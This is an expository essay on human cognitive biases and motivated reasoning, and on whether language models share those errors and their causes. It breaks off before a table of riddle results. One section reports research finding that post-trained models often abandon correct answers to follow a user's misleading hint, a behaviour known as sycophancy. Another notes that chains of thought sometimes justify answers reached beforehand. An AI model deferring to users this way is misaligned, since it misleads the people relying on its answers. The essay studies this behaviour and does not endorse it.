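Bias is how far a method's estimates are off on average, and variance is how much they change from one sample to another. Suppose an asset's true average return is 2 percentage points above that of assets in general, and its return in a single year typically differs from its own average by 20 points. Assuming that all assets have the same average return gives a bias of 2 and no variance, so the squared error is 4. Averaging the asset's own returns over n years gives no bias but a variance of 400/n, so this method is better only with more than 100 years of data.

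With more data, or larger differences between assets, the complex method performs better. People who use simple rules therefore have to choose one that suits their situation, which can be difficult. The argument also doesn't justify every mental shortcut. In the bat-and-ball and Linda problems there is nothing to estimate from a small sample, and ignoring part of the problem gives the wrong answer.

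### Which answer counts as correct

If people's judgments generally suit their environment, the common answer to a problem might be reasonable and the psychologist's standard wrong. Several critics have argued this about the Linda problem. In ordinary conversation, someone who offers a choice between "bank teller" and "bank teller and active feminist" seems to mean that Linda is not a feminist in the first option. On that reading, judging the second option more probable is not a mistake. Tversky and Kahneman tried to rule out this reading by rewording the first option to say that Linda is a bank teller whether or not she is a feminist. The share of participants who made the error fell from 85 to 57 percent, so the critics are right about some participants, but most still made the error.

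Gigerenzer's deeper objection is that the rules of probability may not apply to Linda. Some statisticians define probability as how often something happens in a long series of cases. Linda is one person, so on this definition there is no probability that she is a bank teller. But people often have to judge single cases, such as whether a particular patient has cancer, and need some standard for doing it well.

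Stanovich and West proposed using intelligence to help settle such disputes. If the standard answer is correct, people who understand a problem better should be more likely to give it. They gave the Linda problem to 150 students, of whom 121 made the usual error. The 29 who avoided it scored 82 points higher on the SAT on average, or about three quarters of a standard deviation. Because so few avoided the error, this difference corresponds to a correlation of only about .28. On a version of the Wason selection task called the Destination Problem, the 17 of 214 students who chose the right cards scored 83 points higher than the rest. These results are awkward for the view that the common answer is right, which implies that abler students are more often wrong.

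The same test gives a strange result for medical-test problems stated in percentages. The standard answer to one version of the virus problem described earlier is about 2 percent, but students who answered above 90 percent had higher average ability than those who answered below 10 percent. By Stanovich and West's reasoning, this casts doubt on the standard answer, and some philosophers do reject it for such problems. But if the person tested was picked at random, simple counting gives about 2 percent. Ability seems a reasonable guide to interpreting an ambiguous question, but not to what follows once its meaning is clear.

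### Claims about the distant past

A familiar social rule can help even more than a change of format. In Stanovich and West's research, 8 percent of students solved the Destination Problem, whose rule isn't about what people should do, but 67 percent solved a version in which they checked whether people drinking beer were over 21. Cosmides attributes good performance on some problems of this kind to an evolved ability to detect cheating on social agreements. Other psychologists think people learn general rules about permission from everyday life. Students know about age limits on alcohol from experience, so their success doesn't show whether the ability is inherited or learned.

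Evolutionary explanations often face this difficulty, because nobody can observe how our ancestors reasoned, and it is easy to imagine a past in which almost any present habit was useful. Gigerenzer and Hoffrage did better by predicting which formats would help before they ran their experiments. But they based those predictions on how much calculation each format requires, so those predictions would hold equally well if the mind had no special affinity for counts.

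Researchers can avoid the problem by studying the present environment, which they can measure. For *Meta-learning ecological priors from large language models explains human learning* (2025), Jagadish, Thalmann and colleagues used Claude 2, a language model from 2023, to write thousands of realistic learning problems, such as predicting people's weight from the calories they eat. In about 75 percent of the problems with a single clue, a straight line related the clue to the answer, and most of these lines sloped upward. They then trained a small neural network on the problems. Like people, it learned rising lines more easily than falling ones, and across 15 experiments it predicted human behavior better than several established psychological models did.

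These results support the idea that some human biases fit the world people live in. Expecting two quantities to rise together is a mistake in an experiment where one falls as the other rises, but it is a good first guess elsewhere. The results don't show that people inherited this expectation, because the network acquired it entirely by learning.

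## Motivated cognition

Motivated cognition is reasoning steered by the wish to reach a particular conclusion, such as that a favorite drink is safe. Unlike most of the causes described so far, it affects only people who care what the answer is. Intelligent people also want particular conclusions to be true, so it may help explain why intelligence does so little to prevent some errors.

In many experiments by the 1970s, people had drawn flattering conclusions about themselves. Critics replied that people might simply have found these conclusions plausible, given what they already believed. A student who usually does well, for instance, has some reason to blame a bad mark on a bad test. In *The Case for Motivated Reasoning*, Kunda (1990) tried to advance the debate by explaining how a wish could affect a belief.

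### How a wish affects a belief

Kunda distinguishes accuracy goals, the wish to be right whatever the answer is, from directional goals, the wish for a particular answer. Accuracy goals make people think harder and often better. In several experiments, participants who expected to have to justify their judgments relied less on first impressions, but only if they were told before they saw the information. More effort doesn't help people who know no better method, and it sometimes makes judgments worse. In one experiment, participants who expected to justify their predictions about a person gave more weight to irrelevant details.

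A directional goal affects which memories people search for and which rules they apply to the evidence. In Kunda's account, people try to justify the conclusion they want well enough to convince a neutral observer. They believe they are being objective because they don't notice that they have used only part of what they know. If they can't build a reasonable case, they give up the conclusion.

Rasyid Sanitioso, Kunda and Geoffrey Fong tested how motivation affects memory by leading some participants to see introversion as desirable and others to see extraversion as desirable. The first group was quicker than the second to recall times they had been introverted, and slower to recall times they had been extraverted. In a related study, both extraverts and introverts shifted their descriptions of themselves toward the desirable trait. But the extraverts still rated themselves considerably more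 extraverted than the introverts did, so participants' knowledge of themselves limited the shift.

In another of Kunda's experiments, on standards of evidence, participants read an article claiming that caffeine was dangerous for women. Women who consumed a lot of caffeine were less convinced than women who consumed little. Men who consumed a lot were no more skeptical than other men, which suggests that the women's doubt did not come from some other effect of heavy consumption, such as years of drinking coffee without harm. The difference among women also disappeared when the article described the risks as minor.

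A directional goal can even lead people to use a better rule. In a well-known base-rate problem, a witness says that the car in a hit-and-run accident was green. Participants learn how reliable the witness is and how common green cars are, and they usually ignore the second figure. When Zvi Ginossar and Yaacov Trope asked participants to answer as the lawyer for the green car company, the participants used that figure. Kunda admits that playing a lawyer may have made them think harder about everything, but in either case they already knew the rule and needed a reason to apply it.

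The most convincing experiments assign the goal at random, so differences in earlier beliefs can't explain the results. In one, William Klein and Kunda told participants that they would play a history quiz with a man who had just got a perfect score on some sample questions. Those who expected him to be their partner rated his ability higher than those who expected him to be their opponent. Those expecting an opponent also thought that luck mattered more in the game.

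### Myside bias and ability

In 2007 Stanovich and West reported two experiments with 1,484 university students that tested whether cognitive ability reduces myside bias, the tendency to favor one's own prior opinion. They recorded each student's sex, smoking, drinking and strength of religious belief, then asked the students to rate a disputed factual claim related to each. Nobody told the students to set their own position aside. The researchers measured bias as the difference between groups' average ratings, such as smokers' and nonsmokers' ratings of the claim about smoking. In eight comparisons across the two experiments, they found very little evidence that this difference was smaller among students with higher ability, as it would be if ability reduced the bias.

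The design may be partly responsible, because ability helps most when something alerts people to the need to think, and nothing here did. But Stanovich, West and Toplak (2013) describe a study that asked people to write arguments both for and against their own position, which makes the other side hard to overlook. People still wrote more arguments for their own side, and the size of the imbalance was unrelated to cognitive ability. Most of this evidence comes from university students, whose abilities vary less than the whole population's, which weakens correlations. This narrower range can't be the whole explanation, though, because several other biases do correlate with ability among students.

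Questionnaires on actively open-minded thinking don't predict myside bias either, although they predict performance on most other bias tasks. Stanovich and Toplak call this a paradox, because avoiding myside bias is close to the definition of open-mindedness. One study from their group measured myside bias and thinking dispositions in two ways each, and none of the four correlations between them was statistically significant. Another team found that liberals and conservatives who scored high on open-mindedness disagreed more about climate change than those who scored low, but later work did not replicate this.

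Stanovich and Toplak offer an explanation for why open-mindedness correlates with belief bias but not with myside bias. Belief bias usually involves ordinary beliefs that people would give up without distress, while myside bias involves what Stanovich and Toplak call convictions. You would accept being told that roses on another planet were always brown, but if you heard that people there considered the left-handed morally inferior, you would want to argue. Stanovich and Toplak think that setting a conviction aside takes far more detachment than resisting the intuitive wrong answer in the Linda problem. They add that people may never notice a conflict when they judge evidence about a conviction, in which case being willing to reconsider would not help.

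Stanovich and Toplak also note that convictions often concern questions that no observation could settle, such as whether a country spends too much on health care. This seems less important than emotional commitment, since people also take sides on factual questions, such as whether a gun ban reduces crime.

They also found that people who show strong myside bias on one issue don't tend to show it on others, while some issues reliably produce more of it than others. This may explain more, because if the bias depends mainly on the belief and not on the person, no test of a person's general qualities, such as intelligence or open-mindedness, will predict it well.

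It is also unclear how much of myside bias is irrational. Someone with good grounds for an opinion should be suspicious of evidence against it, and Stanovich and Toplak accept that this caution is often reasonable.

### Whether ability makes it worse

Kunda suspected that people who want a particular answer might become more biased by thinking harder, because they would find more ways to justify it. Ability could have the same effect. Kahan, Peters and colleagues (2017), in *Motivated numeracy and enlightened self-government*, tested this on 1,111 American adults. They first measured numeracy, which is skill with numbers together with the habit of using it, in a test of nine questions. Each participant then saw a table of results from an invented study, either of a skin cream or of a ban on carrying concealed handguns. *Cognitive support for political partisans' understanding of policy data*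 gives an example of such a table:

| | Crime increased | Crime decreased |
|---|---|---|
| Cities with gun control | 223 | 75 |
| Cities without gun control | 107 | 21 |

Crime increased in 223 of the 298 cities with gun control (75 percent) and in 107 of the 128 cities without it (84 percent), so the table favors gun control. At a glance, though, gun control seems to increase crime, because 223 is the largest number in the table. Swapping the column headings reverses both the correct answer and the tempting one, so each answer was welcome to liberals in one version and to conservatives in the other.

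When the table was about skin cream, more numerate participants did better and politics made no difference. When it was about a gun ban, numeracy helped mainly if the correct answer suited the participant's politics. Kahan and colleagues estimated that people who had solved seven numeracy questions were 45 percentage points more likely to read the table correctly when the answer suited their politics than when it didn't, compared with 25 points for people who had solved three. This 20-point difference has a margin of error of 16 points, so the true effect could be small.

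Kahan and colleagues think numerate people did the full calculation only when the easy answer was unwelcome, and otherwise accepted it like everyone else. They also argue that reasoning this selectively can serve a person's interests, so it may be instrumentally rational to hold an epistemically irrational belief. One citizen's opinion on gun control has no effect on crime, but a citizen can lose the trust of friends and colleagues by holding an opinion they reject.

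The result has not held up well. In *No association between numerical ability and politically motivated reasoning*, Stagnaro, Tappin and Rand (2023) count one successful independent replication, in Australia, six failures and three mixed results. The original team had objected that replications used small samples of people who were easy to recruit. Stagnaro and colleagues therefore tested 2,355 people from a nationally representative American panel, after one of the original authors confirmed that the panel was suitable. They used the original numbers and five topics: gun control, health care, illegal immigration, police accountability and taxes.

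Participants were 9 points more likely to answer correctly when the answer suited their politics, but numeracy improved accuracy almost equally whether the answer suited them or not. On gun control, the topic of the original study, an answer that suited their politics raised accuracy by 19 points among people below the median in numeracy and by 2 points among those above it, although the interaction with numeracy was not statistically significant.

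Other research gives the idea little more support. *Science beliefs, political ideology, and cognitive sophistication* (Pennycook, Bago and McPhetres) found surprisingly little partisan disagreement on a wide range of contentious scientific issues, and only weak evidence that cognitive sophistication increases it. In *COVID-19 and Politically Motivated Reasoning*, 1,114 Americans read similar tables about masks, vaccines and lockdowns, and Democrats and Republicans did about equally well on all of them.

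There is currently no good reason to think that ability generally makes motivated reasoning worse. There is better evidence for the weaker claim that ability gives little protection against it. In the study by Stagnaro and colleagues, numerate people made fewer mistakes overall, but across the five topics their accuracy depended as much as other people's on whether the correct answer was welcome.

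### The same pattern without a motive

Even the 9-point advantage might not come from what people want to be true. Tappin, Pennycook and Rand (2020), in *Thinking clearly about causal inferences of politically motivated reasoning*, criticize experiments that describe the same study to everyone but vary whether its conclusion is politically welcome. Varying the conclusion changes whether people expect it to be true as well as whether they want it to be.

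Expectations alone can make a fair-minded person treat identical studies differently. Suppose that half of all studies are sound and always reach the right answer, while the other half are worthless and support either side equally often. Someone who is 90 percent sure that gun bans reduce crime then reads a study that agrees:

P(sound | agrees) = (0.5 × 0.9) / (0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.5) ≈ 0.64

If the study disagrees, 0.1 replaces 0.9 in the calculation, and the probability that the study is sound falls to about 0.17. This person should trust the first study nearly four times as much as the second, even though both use the same methods and the person doesn't want either result to be true.

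Kahan and colleagues asked only what the table showed, so a participant's opinion of gun bans had no bearing on the correct answer. But it could still affect which participants checked their work, since people tend to recheck a surprising result, just as they add up a restaurant bill again when the total surprises them. *Rethinking the link between cognitive sophistication and politically motivated reasoning* points out that political identity and prior factual beliefs often go together in these experiments. If abler people rely more on what they already believe, they could appear more partisan without being more politically motivated.

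Kahan accepts part of this argument. *Politically Motivated Reasoning Paradigm*, from Kahan's Cultural Cognition Project, explains that people who keep their opinion after reading contrary evidence may have given it its proper weight, because if they started out nearly certain, they would end up only slightly less so.

Stagnaro and colleagues tried to separate the two influences by also measuring whether the answer matched each participant's prior beliefs about the topic. Controlling for this lowered the effect of political identity only from 9 points to 8, which suggests that expectation is not the only cause. But a survey measures prior beliefs imperfectly, so some of their influence may remain in the 8 points. Conversely, people may have acquired their prior beliefs through earlier wishful thinking, in which case controlling for those beliefs would hide part of the motive's effect. Experiments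 that assign a goal at random, as in the history quiz, avoid both problems. They show that wishes can bias judgment, but not how much political disagreement they cause.

### What motivated cognition requires

For Kunda's explanation to apply, a reasoner needs a stake in the conclusion, which means that one answer must be better for it than another, apart from which is true. The men who read about caffeine had no such stake, and their own consumption didn't affect their judgment. (Whether training rewards give a language model a stake is a separate question.)

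Motivated cognition also requires that the reasoner have some control over what it searches for or how strictly it judges what it finds. A pocket calculator has no such control, so its owner's hopes can't change the total. People can recall one memory instead of another, or demand a larger sample from a study whose findings they dislike, so their wishes can influence their conclusions without their noticing.

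Finally, the reasoner has to need a justification for the belief they want. In an experiment by Allen Omoto and Eugene Borgida, white men who expected to date a white woman didn't rate her as any more likable than did men who expected only a brief meeting. In similar experiments, people usually like someone more if they expect to date them, but these men knew little about the woman except her taste in things like food and colors. Kunda concludes that they had too little information to justify the impression they wanted. If people didn't need justification, the men could have liked her more anyway, and extraverts who wanted to be introverts could have believed that they were.

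## Whether a shared error shows a shared cause

Every explanation of human error so far depends on a condition in the person, such as a rule they never learned or a stake in the conclusion. A language model can make the same errors without that condition.

Suppose a model answers the bat-and-ball problem by saying that the ball costs ten cents. It may have copied the mistake from its training text, since many web pages about the problem mention that answer. It may have had to answer at once, like a hurried person, with no room to write out the check. Or post-training may have reinforced the error, for instance if raters liked short, confident answers and didn't check the arithmetic. The same wrong answer would need a different remedy in each case: better training text, more computation or better rewards.

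Shah, Warstadt and colleagues (2026), in *On the use of foundation models in cognitive science*, argue that a model's close match with human behavior doesn't by itself explain that behavior. A single model that reproduces a human pattern shows at most that such a system can produce it. To find out what is necessary for the pattern, researchers have to compare models that differ in design, training or size, or remove a component and see whether the pattern remains.

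### Changing the supposed cause

Testing for a shared cause means checking whether the condition that causes the error in humans is also present in the AI system and, if it is, whether changing that condition changes the error as the explanation predicts.

| Explanation | Condition in people | Change to try in a model |
|---|---|---|
| Saved effort | Thinking has a cost | Allow more or less computation |
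| Weak dispositions | Ability goes unused without a prompt | Ask for a check without saying how to do it |
| Missing or false mindware | The person never learned the rule, or learned a bad one | Teach the rule, or correct the training text |
| Evolutionary mismatch | Circumstances have changed since the tendency formed | Bring training and use closer together |
| Motivated cognition | One answer is better for the reasoner | Change which answer training rewards |

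One change can have several effects. For example, extra tokens give a model time to check its answer, but also room to recall a rule it had learned weakly, so an improvement would fit two rows of the table. Raising the token limit also may not make a model think longer. In *The Long Road to the Same Answer*, Kraishan (2026) limited several reasoning models to 1,024, 4,096 and 8,192 thinking tokens. GPT-5.1 used about 117 tokens at every setting, so comparing the settings can't show how longer thought affects that model.

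Reading a model's chain of thought can't replace the test. Shah and colleagues cite evidence that a chain of thought sometimes justifies an answer the model had already reached, or leaves out what led to it.

Passing the test wouldn't mean that brains and networks work alike inside. *You Can't Fight in Here! This is BBS!* (2026) discusses an objection from Resnik, who compares language models to boxes belonging to aliens and asks why anyone would expect their insides to correspond to the human mind. The paper accepts that the differences are important, but replies that systems with different designs can arrive at similar representations, as artificial networks and the human visual system seem to have done. This dispute matters less than it might seem for the causes of error, because if more time reduces an error in both people and models, lack of time is a cause in both, even if they work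 differently inside.

### Human-like and unlike errors

The question of a shared cause arises only if the errors are alike, and early studies disagreed on whether they are. *Language models show human-like content effects on reasoning tasks* (Lampinen, Dasgupta and colleagues, 2022) tested people and models for belief bias on newly written syllogisms. A revised version covered Chinchilla, PaLM 2 and GPT-3.5, and all of them, like people, judged arguments partly by whether the conclusion was believable. Syllogisms that people found hard also tended to be hard for the models, even among syllogisms of the same type. On much easier inferences, both people and models did well, and believability had no detectable effect on accuracy.

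Macmillan-Scott and Musolesi (2024), in *(Ir)rationality and Cognitive Biases in Large Language Models*, gave seven models twelve classic problems, ten times each. Most of the wrong answers were not the usual human ones. GPT-3.5 gave the typical human error in 22 percent of its responses, more than any other model, but was wrong in some other way in 44 percent. For GPT-4 the figures were 4 and 15 percent. In the Monty Hall problem, a contestant picks one of three doors, the host opens another to reveal a goat, and the contestant may switch. Llama 2 7B wrote that staying would lose and switching would win, then concluded that the choice made no difference. People also get this problem wrong, but they seldom reason that way.

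The models also gave different answers to the same question on different runs, which Macmillan-Scott and Musolesi count as another kind of irrationality. This inconsistency is hard to compare with people's, because chatbots usually generate their words partly at random and psychologists normally give each person a problem only once.

The two studies are compatible, because one compared accuracy between conditions and the other classified individual mistakes. Hou, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *CogBattery*, did both with 54 models whose weights anyone can download. In one task, the model sees a series of letters and reports whether each matches the one two places earlier. Like people, models gave more false alarms when a letter resembled a match. But they also gave false alarms for 33 percent of the other nonmatching letters, compared with 7 percent for people. In the Stroop task, which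 requires naming a color while ignoring a conflicting color word, the conflict raised errors by 37 percentage points in models and 5 in people. Among the nine models with at least 27 billion parameters, most of the difference from people disappeared on the Stroop task but not on the letter task. Hou and colleagues tested no closed models, and only three of the 54 wrote out their reasoning before answering, so the results don't describe the strongest systems of 2026.

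Some stronger models show almost none of the bias that Lampinen and colleagues found. *Understanding Syllogistic Reasoning in LLMs from Formal and Natural Language Perspectives* (2025) compared accuracy on syllogisms where logic agreed with intuition and where the two conflicted. The difference averaged 11 points across 14 models. It was 47 points for the small Llama 3.2 3B, but about 1 point for Gemini 2.5 Pro, Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-OSS-20B. Writing out a chain of thought doesn't guarantee a small difference, since it was 28 points for the reasoning model Qwen3-Next 80B.

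Results are more mixed on problems without a provable answer. Knipper, Knipper and colleagues (2025), in *The Bias is in the Details*, tested 45 models on eight biases and found behavior consistent with the bias in 18 to 57 percent of cases. Zhou, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Rationality Check! Benchmarking the Rationality of Large Language Models*, found a high level of rationality overall, with some responses close to people's and others very different. Kraishan tested seven models, including Claude Haiku 4.5 and GPT-5.1, on management decisions designed to elicit six biases. Only anchoring went in the human direction. Framing reliably moved the models' choices in the opposite direction, and loss aversion, confirmation bias and escalation of commitment (persisting with a failing plan) leaned that way too. The details are uncertain because there were only five scenarios per bias, but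 an explanation of a human bias can't account for the opposite bias in a model.

Researchers have drawn opposite conclusions from the resemblances that remain. *Reasoning as Pattern Matching* (2026) argues that people and models share mechanisms in everyday reasoning. In its experiments, changing one word reversed the right answer to a simple question about cause and effect, and people and models failed in similar ways. People's accuracy was fairly consistent when they saw the questions again (a correlation of .60), so they weren't guessing. *CogBias* (2026) attributes models' biases to statistical patterns in training text and considers them fundamentally different from human heuristics, which are shaped by evolution and limited resources. It offers this distinction as a caution about terminology and did not test it.

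Neither argument is conclusive. Changing a word in a question shows where reasoners fail, but doesn't alter the supposed cause of the failure. Learning from statistical patterns isn't unique to machines, since some human biases also fit the patterns in people's surroundings. *How Language Models Conflate Logical Validity with Plausibility* (2025) describes the mechanism of belief bias in models as poorly understood. Work by Kim and others, summarized in *UFAL-CUNI at SemEval-2026 Task 11* (2026), offers a clue. They traced the parts of a network involved in reasoning and found that models learn rules of logic that are independent of content, but that these rules are entangled with knowledge of the world.

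### Limits on time, computation and communication

There is also a general reason to expect people and machines to err differently. Griffiths (2020), in *Understanding Human Intelligence through Human Limitations*, argues that three limits shape the human mind: people have only one lifetime to learn in, one brain to compute with, and no way to copy what is in one brain into another. Many features of human thought are solutions to the problems these limits create, so we shouldn't expect a system without the limits to have the same features.

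People have to learn from little data because their time is limited. Someone who needed thousands of examples to recognize a tiger wouldn't survive to see them all. Griffiths points out that a person has to learn everything from less than a million hours of experience. A million hours of nonstop speech at 150 words a minute would be 9 billion words. GPT-3, a model from 2020, was trained on over 400 billion tokens, which is more than 30 times as much text even allowing for tokens that are only parts of words.

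This limit hardly applies to pretraining, but it can apply when a model is in use. A model may have to infer what a new user wants from a few messages, or a hidden rule from three examples. Griffiths expected machines to resemble people more in such cases, and in sciences where data are scarce.

People have limited computation because a brain has a fixed capacity. Griffiths's example is the Rubik's cube. Computers have found a solution of at most 20 moves from every starting position, but these solutions have little structure and fill a gigantic table. The fastest human solvers need around 50 moves, using methods that fit in a short booklet. They break the problem into subgoals, such as completing one side first, but a system with enough computation wouldn't need to.

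Language models don't have the human form of this limit. *Less is More* (2025) notes that the brain's energy supply severely restricts how much people can keep in mind, while a model can combine thousands of texts. The models that Hou and colleagues tested repeated lists of nine digits correctly 75 percent of the time, compared with 33 percent for people. But when the task was to repeat three digits in reverse order, the models were correct only 61 percent of the time, compared with 96 percent for people. The digits stayed visible to the models, so this was not a test of their memory, but the results suggest that models and people have difficulty for different reasons.

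Models in 2026 still have limited computation, because each token they generate takes time and money. According to *From Grind to Grasp* (2026), developers often compare a new model with its predecessors by plotting performance against tokens used or cost. However, the user or developer pays for those tokens, and the cost affects how a model answers only if someone caps tokens, chooses a low-effort setting, or penalizes long answers in training. In resource rationality, by contrast, the thinker spends its own time and effort on thinking.

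Communication is the limit that applies least to machines. Developers can copy a model's weights exactly, so every copy starts with everything the original learned, whereas people have to rely on language, teaching and writing to pass on what they know. But copies working together on a task mostly exchange text, and can misunderstand or omit things much as people do.

Griffiths's argument predicts differences in what systems need to do, but a system can also pick up the effects of a limit it doesn't have. Language models learn from text by people who were short of time and computation, and that text contains their shortcuts. We should therefore expect human-like errors to disappear only where training doesn't pass them on or where it corrects them.

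### When less computation makes errors simpler

Reasoning models with an adjustable effort setting let researchers apply the second part of the test to limited computation. LeGris, Mondorf and colleagues (2026), in *Synthesizing symbolic models of human and machine reasoning at scale*, studied mistakes on ARC, a set of puzzles in which the solver has to work out a hidden rule from a few pairs of colored grids and apply it to a new grid. For each puzzle, they started with a short computer program that solves it correctly, had a language model suggest small edits, and kept the edited versions that exactly reproduced a wrong answer that a person or model had given. This worked for about half of the errors by people and by models. As a control, they ran the same procedure on correct answers.

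The programs that matched people's errors were 14 to 22 percentage points shorter, relative to the correct program, than the editing procedure alone would have made them. Many of the rules fitted only some of the examples, most often the first ones shown, as would be expected if people go through the examples in order and stop when a rule seems good enough.

The models made simpler mistakes when they had less computation:

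| Model and effort setting | Puzzles solved | Shortening of error programs, compared with controls |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-120B, low | 25% | 29% |
| GPT-OSS-120B, medium | 51% | 23% |
| GPT-OSS-120B, high | 72% | 19% |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 81% | 12% |

The first three rows are the best evidence that limited computation is a cause of oversimplified rules in GPT-OSS-120B, because the model is the same and only the effort differs. The evidence that people oversimplify for the same reason is weaker, because LeGris and colleagues didn't vary how long people thought. Also, a program that reproduces an answer may not be the rule that the person or model used, and several programs often fitted the same answer.

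The errors differed in some respects. At low effort, more of the model's mistakes had no recognizable relation to the correct rule. Which puzzles were hard also differed between people and models. Their success rates correlated at only .30 to .34, compared with .49 to .82 between different models or settings. Limited computation may explain why both use simple rules, but not which ones they use.

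Anchoring gives the opposite result. In people, a resource-rational explanation is that moving away from the anchor takes time, and they do move further when errors are penalized more heavily. Kraishan's models were also drawn toward anchors, but longer thinking didn't reduce the effect. An instruction to restate every number in the question before answering reduced it in all five scenarios, though with so few scenarios the result fell just short of statistical significance (p = .057). If this holds up, people and models share this error but not its cause. However, a larger change in the amount of thinking might still have had an effect, because the range tested was narrow. Claude Haiku 4.5 averaged no more than 620 thinking tokens at any setting, and DeepSeek-R1 and a reasoning version of Qwen3 had no setting without thinking.

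### Biases before and after post-training

Researchers can also look for causes by finding out when a bias appears during training. A bias that comes from copying text should depend mainly on pretraining, while one that comes from rewards should depend mainly on post-training. Two experiments seem to have opposite results.

Itzhak, Belinkov and Stanovsky (2025), in *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning*, swapped the post-training data of two older open models, OLMo-7B and T5-11B. Each model normally learns to follow instructions from its own set of example answers. They trained each model separately on its own set and on the other's, running each combination three times with different random seeds because chance differences in training can also affect bias. They measured 32 biases by comparing answers to a neutral question with answers to one that contained a biasing element. For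 anchoring, the neutral version asked how much of a budget to allocate, and the biased version first asked whether it should be more than 74 percent.

The models' patterns of bias grouped by pretrained model. If the biases had come from the example answers, models trained on the same examples should have had similar patterns. The patterns of models with different pretraining were on average 12 percent further apart than those of models with the same pretraining. Grouping the models by example answers gave a difference of 4 percent, and grouping them at random gave 1 percent. The result was the same for versions of Llama 2 and Mistral that other developers had trained.

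The effect is consistent but modest, since 12 percent leaves a lot of overlap between the groups. It also doesn't show that the models copied their biases from text, because OLMo and T5 differ in design and size as well as in training text, and the experiment can't separate the effects of these differences. Pretraining the same network on different texts would isolate the effect of the text, but Itzhak and colleagues considered that too expensive.

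Gupta, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *How Does Alignment Tuning Shape Representations of Sycophancy and Related Cue-Induced Biases*, tested five families of models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, before and after post-training. They added a misleading cue to multiple-choice questions, such as a user's remark that the answer is C, examples with wrong answers, or a made-up earlier answer from the model itself. (Giving in to the user's opinion is called sycophancy.) They counted how often a model that was right without the cue switched to the answer the cue suggested:

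| Family | Switches before post-training | Switches after post-training |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 | 11 | about 5,950 |
| Gemma 2 | 62 | about 5,220 |
| Mistral | 95 | about 5,630 |
| OLMo 2 | 280 | about 7,150 |
| Qwen 2.5 | 5,580 | about 3,680 |

These counts may exaggerate the contrast, because a model can switch only on questions it first gets right, and a pretrained model may get fewer right in this format. For OLMo 2, Gupta and colleagues also report how often the model switched on the questions it first got right. The rate was 5.3 percent before post-training and 57.7 percent after the first stage of post-training, so most of the difference is real. Qwen may be an exception. Its developers used earlier assistant models to filter its pretraining text and write some of it, so it could have learned an assistant's habits before post-training began, though nobody has tested this.

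Itzhak and colleagues mostly compared finished models with one another, while Gupta and colleagues compared each model with an earlier version of itself. Post-training could be necessary for a bias to appear even if pretraining determines its direction. Some of Itzhak and colleagues' figures fit this. Before post-training, both of their models had almost no belief bias on valid arguments, with scores of 0.04 and −0.03 on a scale from −1 to 1. Afterward, OLMo scored −0.32 and T5 scored 0.50, and most versions' scores kept the same sign when the researchers swapped the example answers.

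The biases also differ, because a model choosing a budget after seeing an anchor makes a judgment and has no answer to abandon. A misleading cue can lead a model away from an answer it would otherwise have got right. When Gupta and colleagues tested such cues, they made the model reply with a single letter, without any reasoning. A model has to take account of what users write to be useful, and learning to do this may also make it easier to mislead. Gupta and colleagues can't rule out this general change in how models use context.

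The results for OLMo 2 narrow down the possible causes. The largest increase in its susceptibility to cues came when the model learned from example answers, before the stages that train on preferences and rewards. Those later stages therefore can't have caused most of the susceptibility, although the examples themselves may have taught the model to go along with the user.

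## How far the three-part mind fits a language model

Weak thinking dispositions can explain a system's errors only if its ability to reason is separate from whatever determines when it reasons. Stanovich's three-part model separates the two in people. AI researchers often make a simpler comparison, treating a language model's direct answers as System 1 thinking and its written-out reasoning as System 2. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) uses the terms this way. *A Dual-Process Perspective on Nudge Susceptibility in LLM-Based GUI Agents* (2026) applies the comparison only to how models behave in the two modes, not to the computation inside them.

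### Early models and the intuitive answer

The best evidence for the comparison comes from experiments in 2022 and 2023. For *Thinking Fast and Slow in Large Language Models* (2022), Hagendorff, Fabi and Kosinski wrote 150 new problems in the style of the Cognitive Reflection Test and gave them to 455 people and to OpenAI's models from GPT-1 to GPT-4. Some were versions of the bat-and-ball problem. In another, a colony of bats doubles every day and fills a cave in 60 days, and the solver has to work out when the cave was half full. The answer is 59 days, but 30 comes to mind first.

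| | Correct | Intuitive error |
|---|---|---|
| People | 38% | 55% |
| GPT-3 (davinci-003) | 5% | 80% |
| ChatGPT-3.5 | 59% | 15% |
| GPT-4 | 96% | 0% |

The smallest models mostly gave confused or irrelevant answers. The intuitive error became common only in models that could understand the question, and then largely disappeared in the chat models, which usually wrote out their working.

To test whether writing out the steps mattered, Hagendorff and colleagues told davinci-003 to use algebra. Its intuitive errors fell from 80 to 29 percent, but its correct answers rose only from 5 to 28 percent, because it often set up or carried out the algebra badly. In Stanovich's terms, writing out the steps did more to help the model reject its first answer than to help it find a better one.

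The reverse experiment supports the comparison less well. When the researchers told the chat models to give only a short answer, ChatGPT-3.5 did about as well as before and GPT-4 fell only from 95 to 88 percent correct. Most of the improvement over GPT-3 therefore didn't depend on written reasoning. Hagendorff and colleagues suggest that the chat models had developed good intuitions, perhaps from similar problems in their training. Davinci-003 could acquire such intuitions from its prompt. With 30 solved examples there, its score on bat-and-ball problems rose from zero to about 78 percent. In a close human parallel, Thompson and colleagues found that able people often have better intuitions.

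### Since 2023

These problems no longer give strong models much trouble, even without written reasoning. In *Code Owns the Simulation, Jev Owns the Evaluation*, Yang, Tang and colleagues (2026) gave the same 150 problems to Jev, a model that returns a probability for each option on a list and writes no reasoning. It picked the correct answer on 99 percent of them. It was also right on 96 percent of control problems where the intuitive answer is correct, so it wasn't just avoiding obvious answers. However, a list of options makes the problems easier, since a model only has to check each one against the question. The problems had also been public for years.

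In *Imperfectly Imperfect*, Weatherhead, Belbasis and colleagues (2026) asked models to play people with different levels of cognitive reflection, and had trouble getting some models to make the intuitive errors people make. Claude Sonnet 4.6, with extended thinking off, got full marks on two short reflection tests in every role, including the least reflective ones. Fewer than 10 percent of people did so. Claude Sonnet 5, Gemini 3.5 Flash and DeepSeek V4-Pro did make some intuitive errors in these roles. Claude Sonnet 5 and DeepSeek V4-Pro had a thinking mode on, so thinking doesn't guarantee correct answers, at least when a model is playing a role. The models may have used it to work out how an unreflective person would answer.

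Models without written reasoning still fall for lures, but the lures can be different from people's. Fascendini, McGregor and colleagues (2026), in *The Riddle Riddle*, took 30 well-known riddles and changed a few words to remove the trick. In one riddle, a cowboy rides into town on Friday, stays three days and rides out on Friday, which is possible because Friday is the horse's name. In the altered version he rides out on Monday, so there is nothing to explain except that Monday is three days after Friday. Nine models, including GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, ran without a thinking mode:

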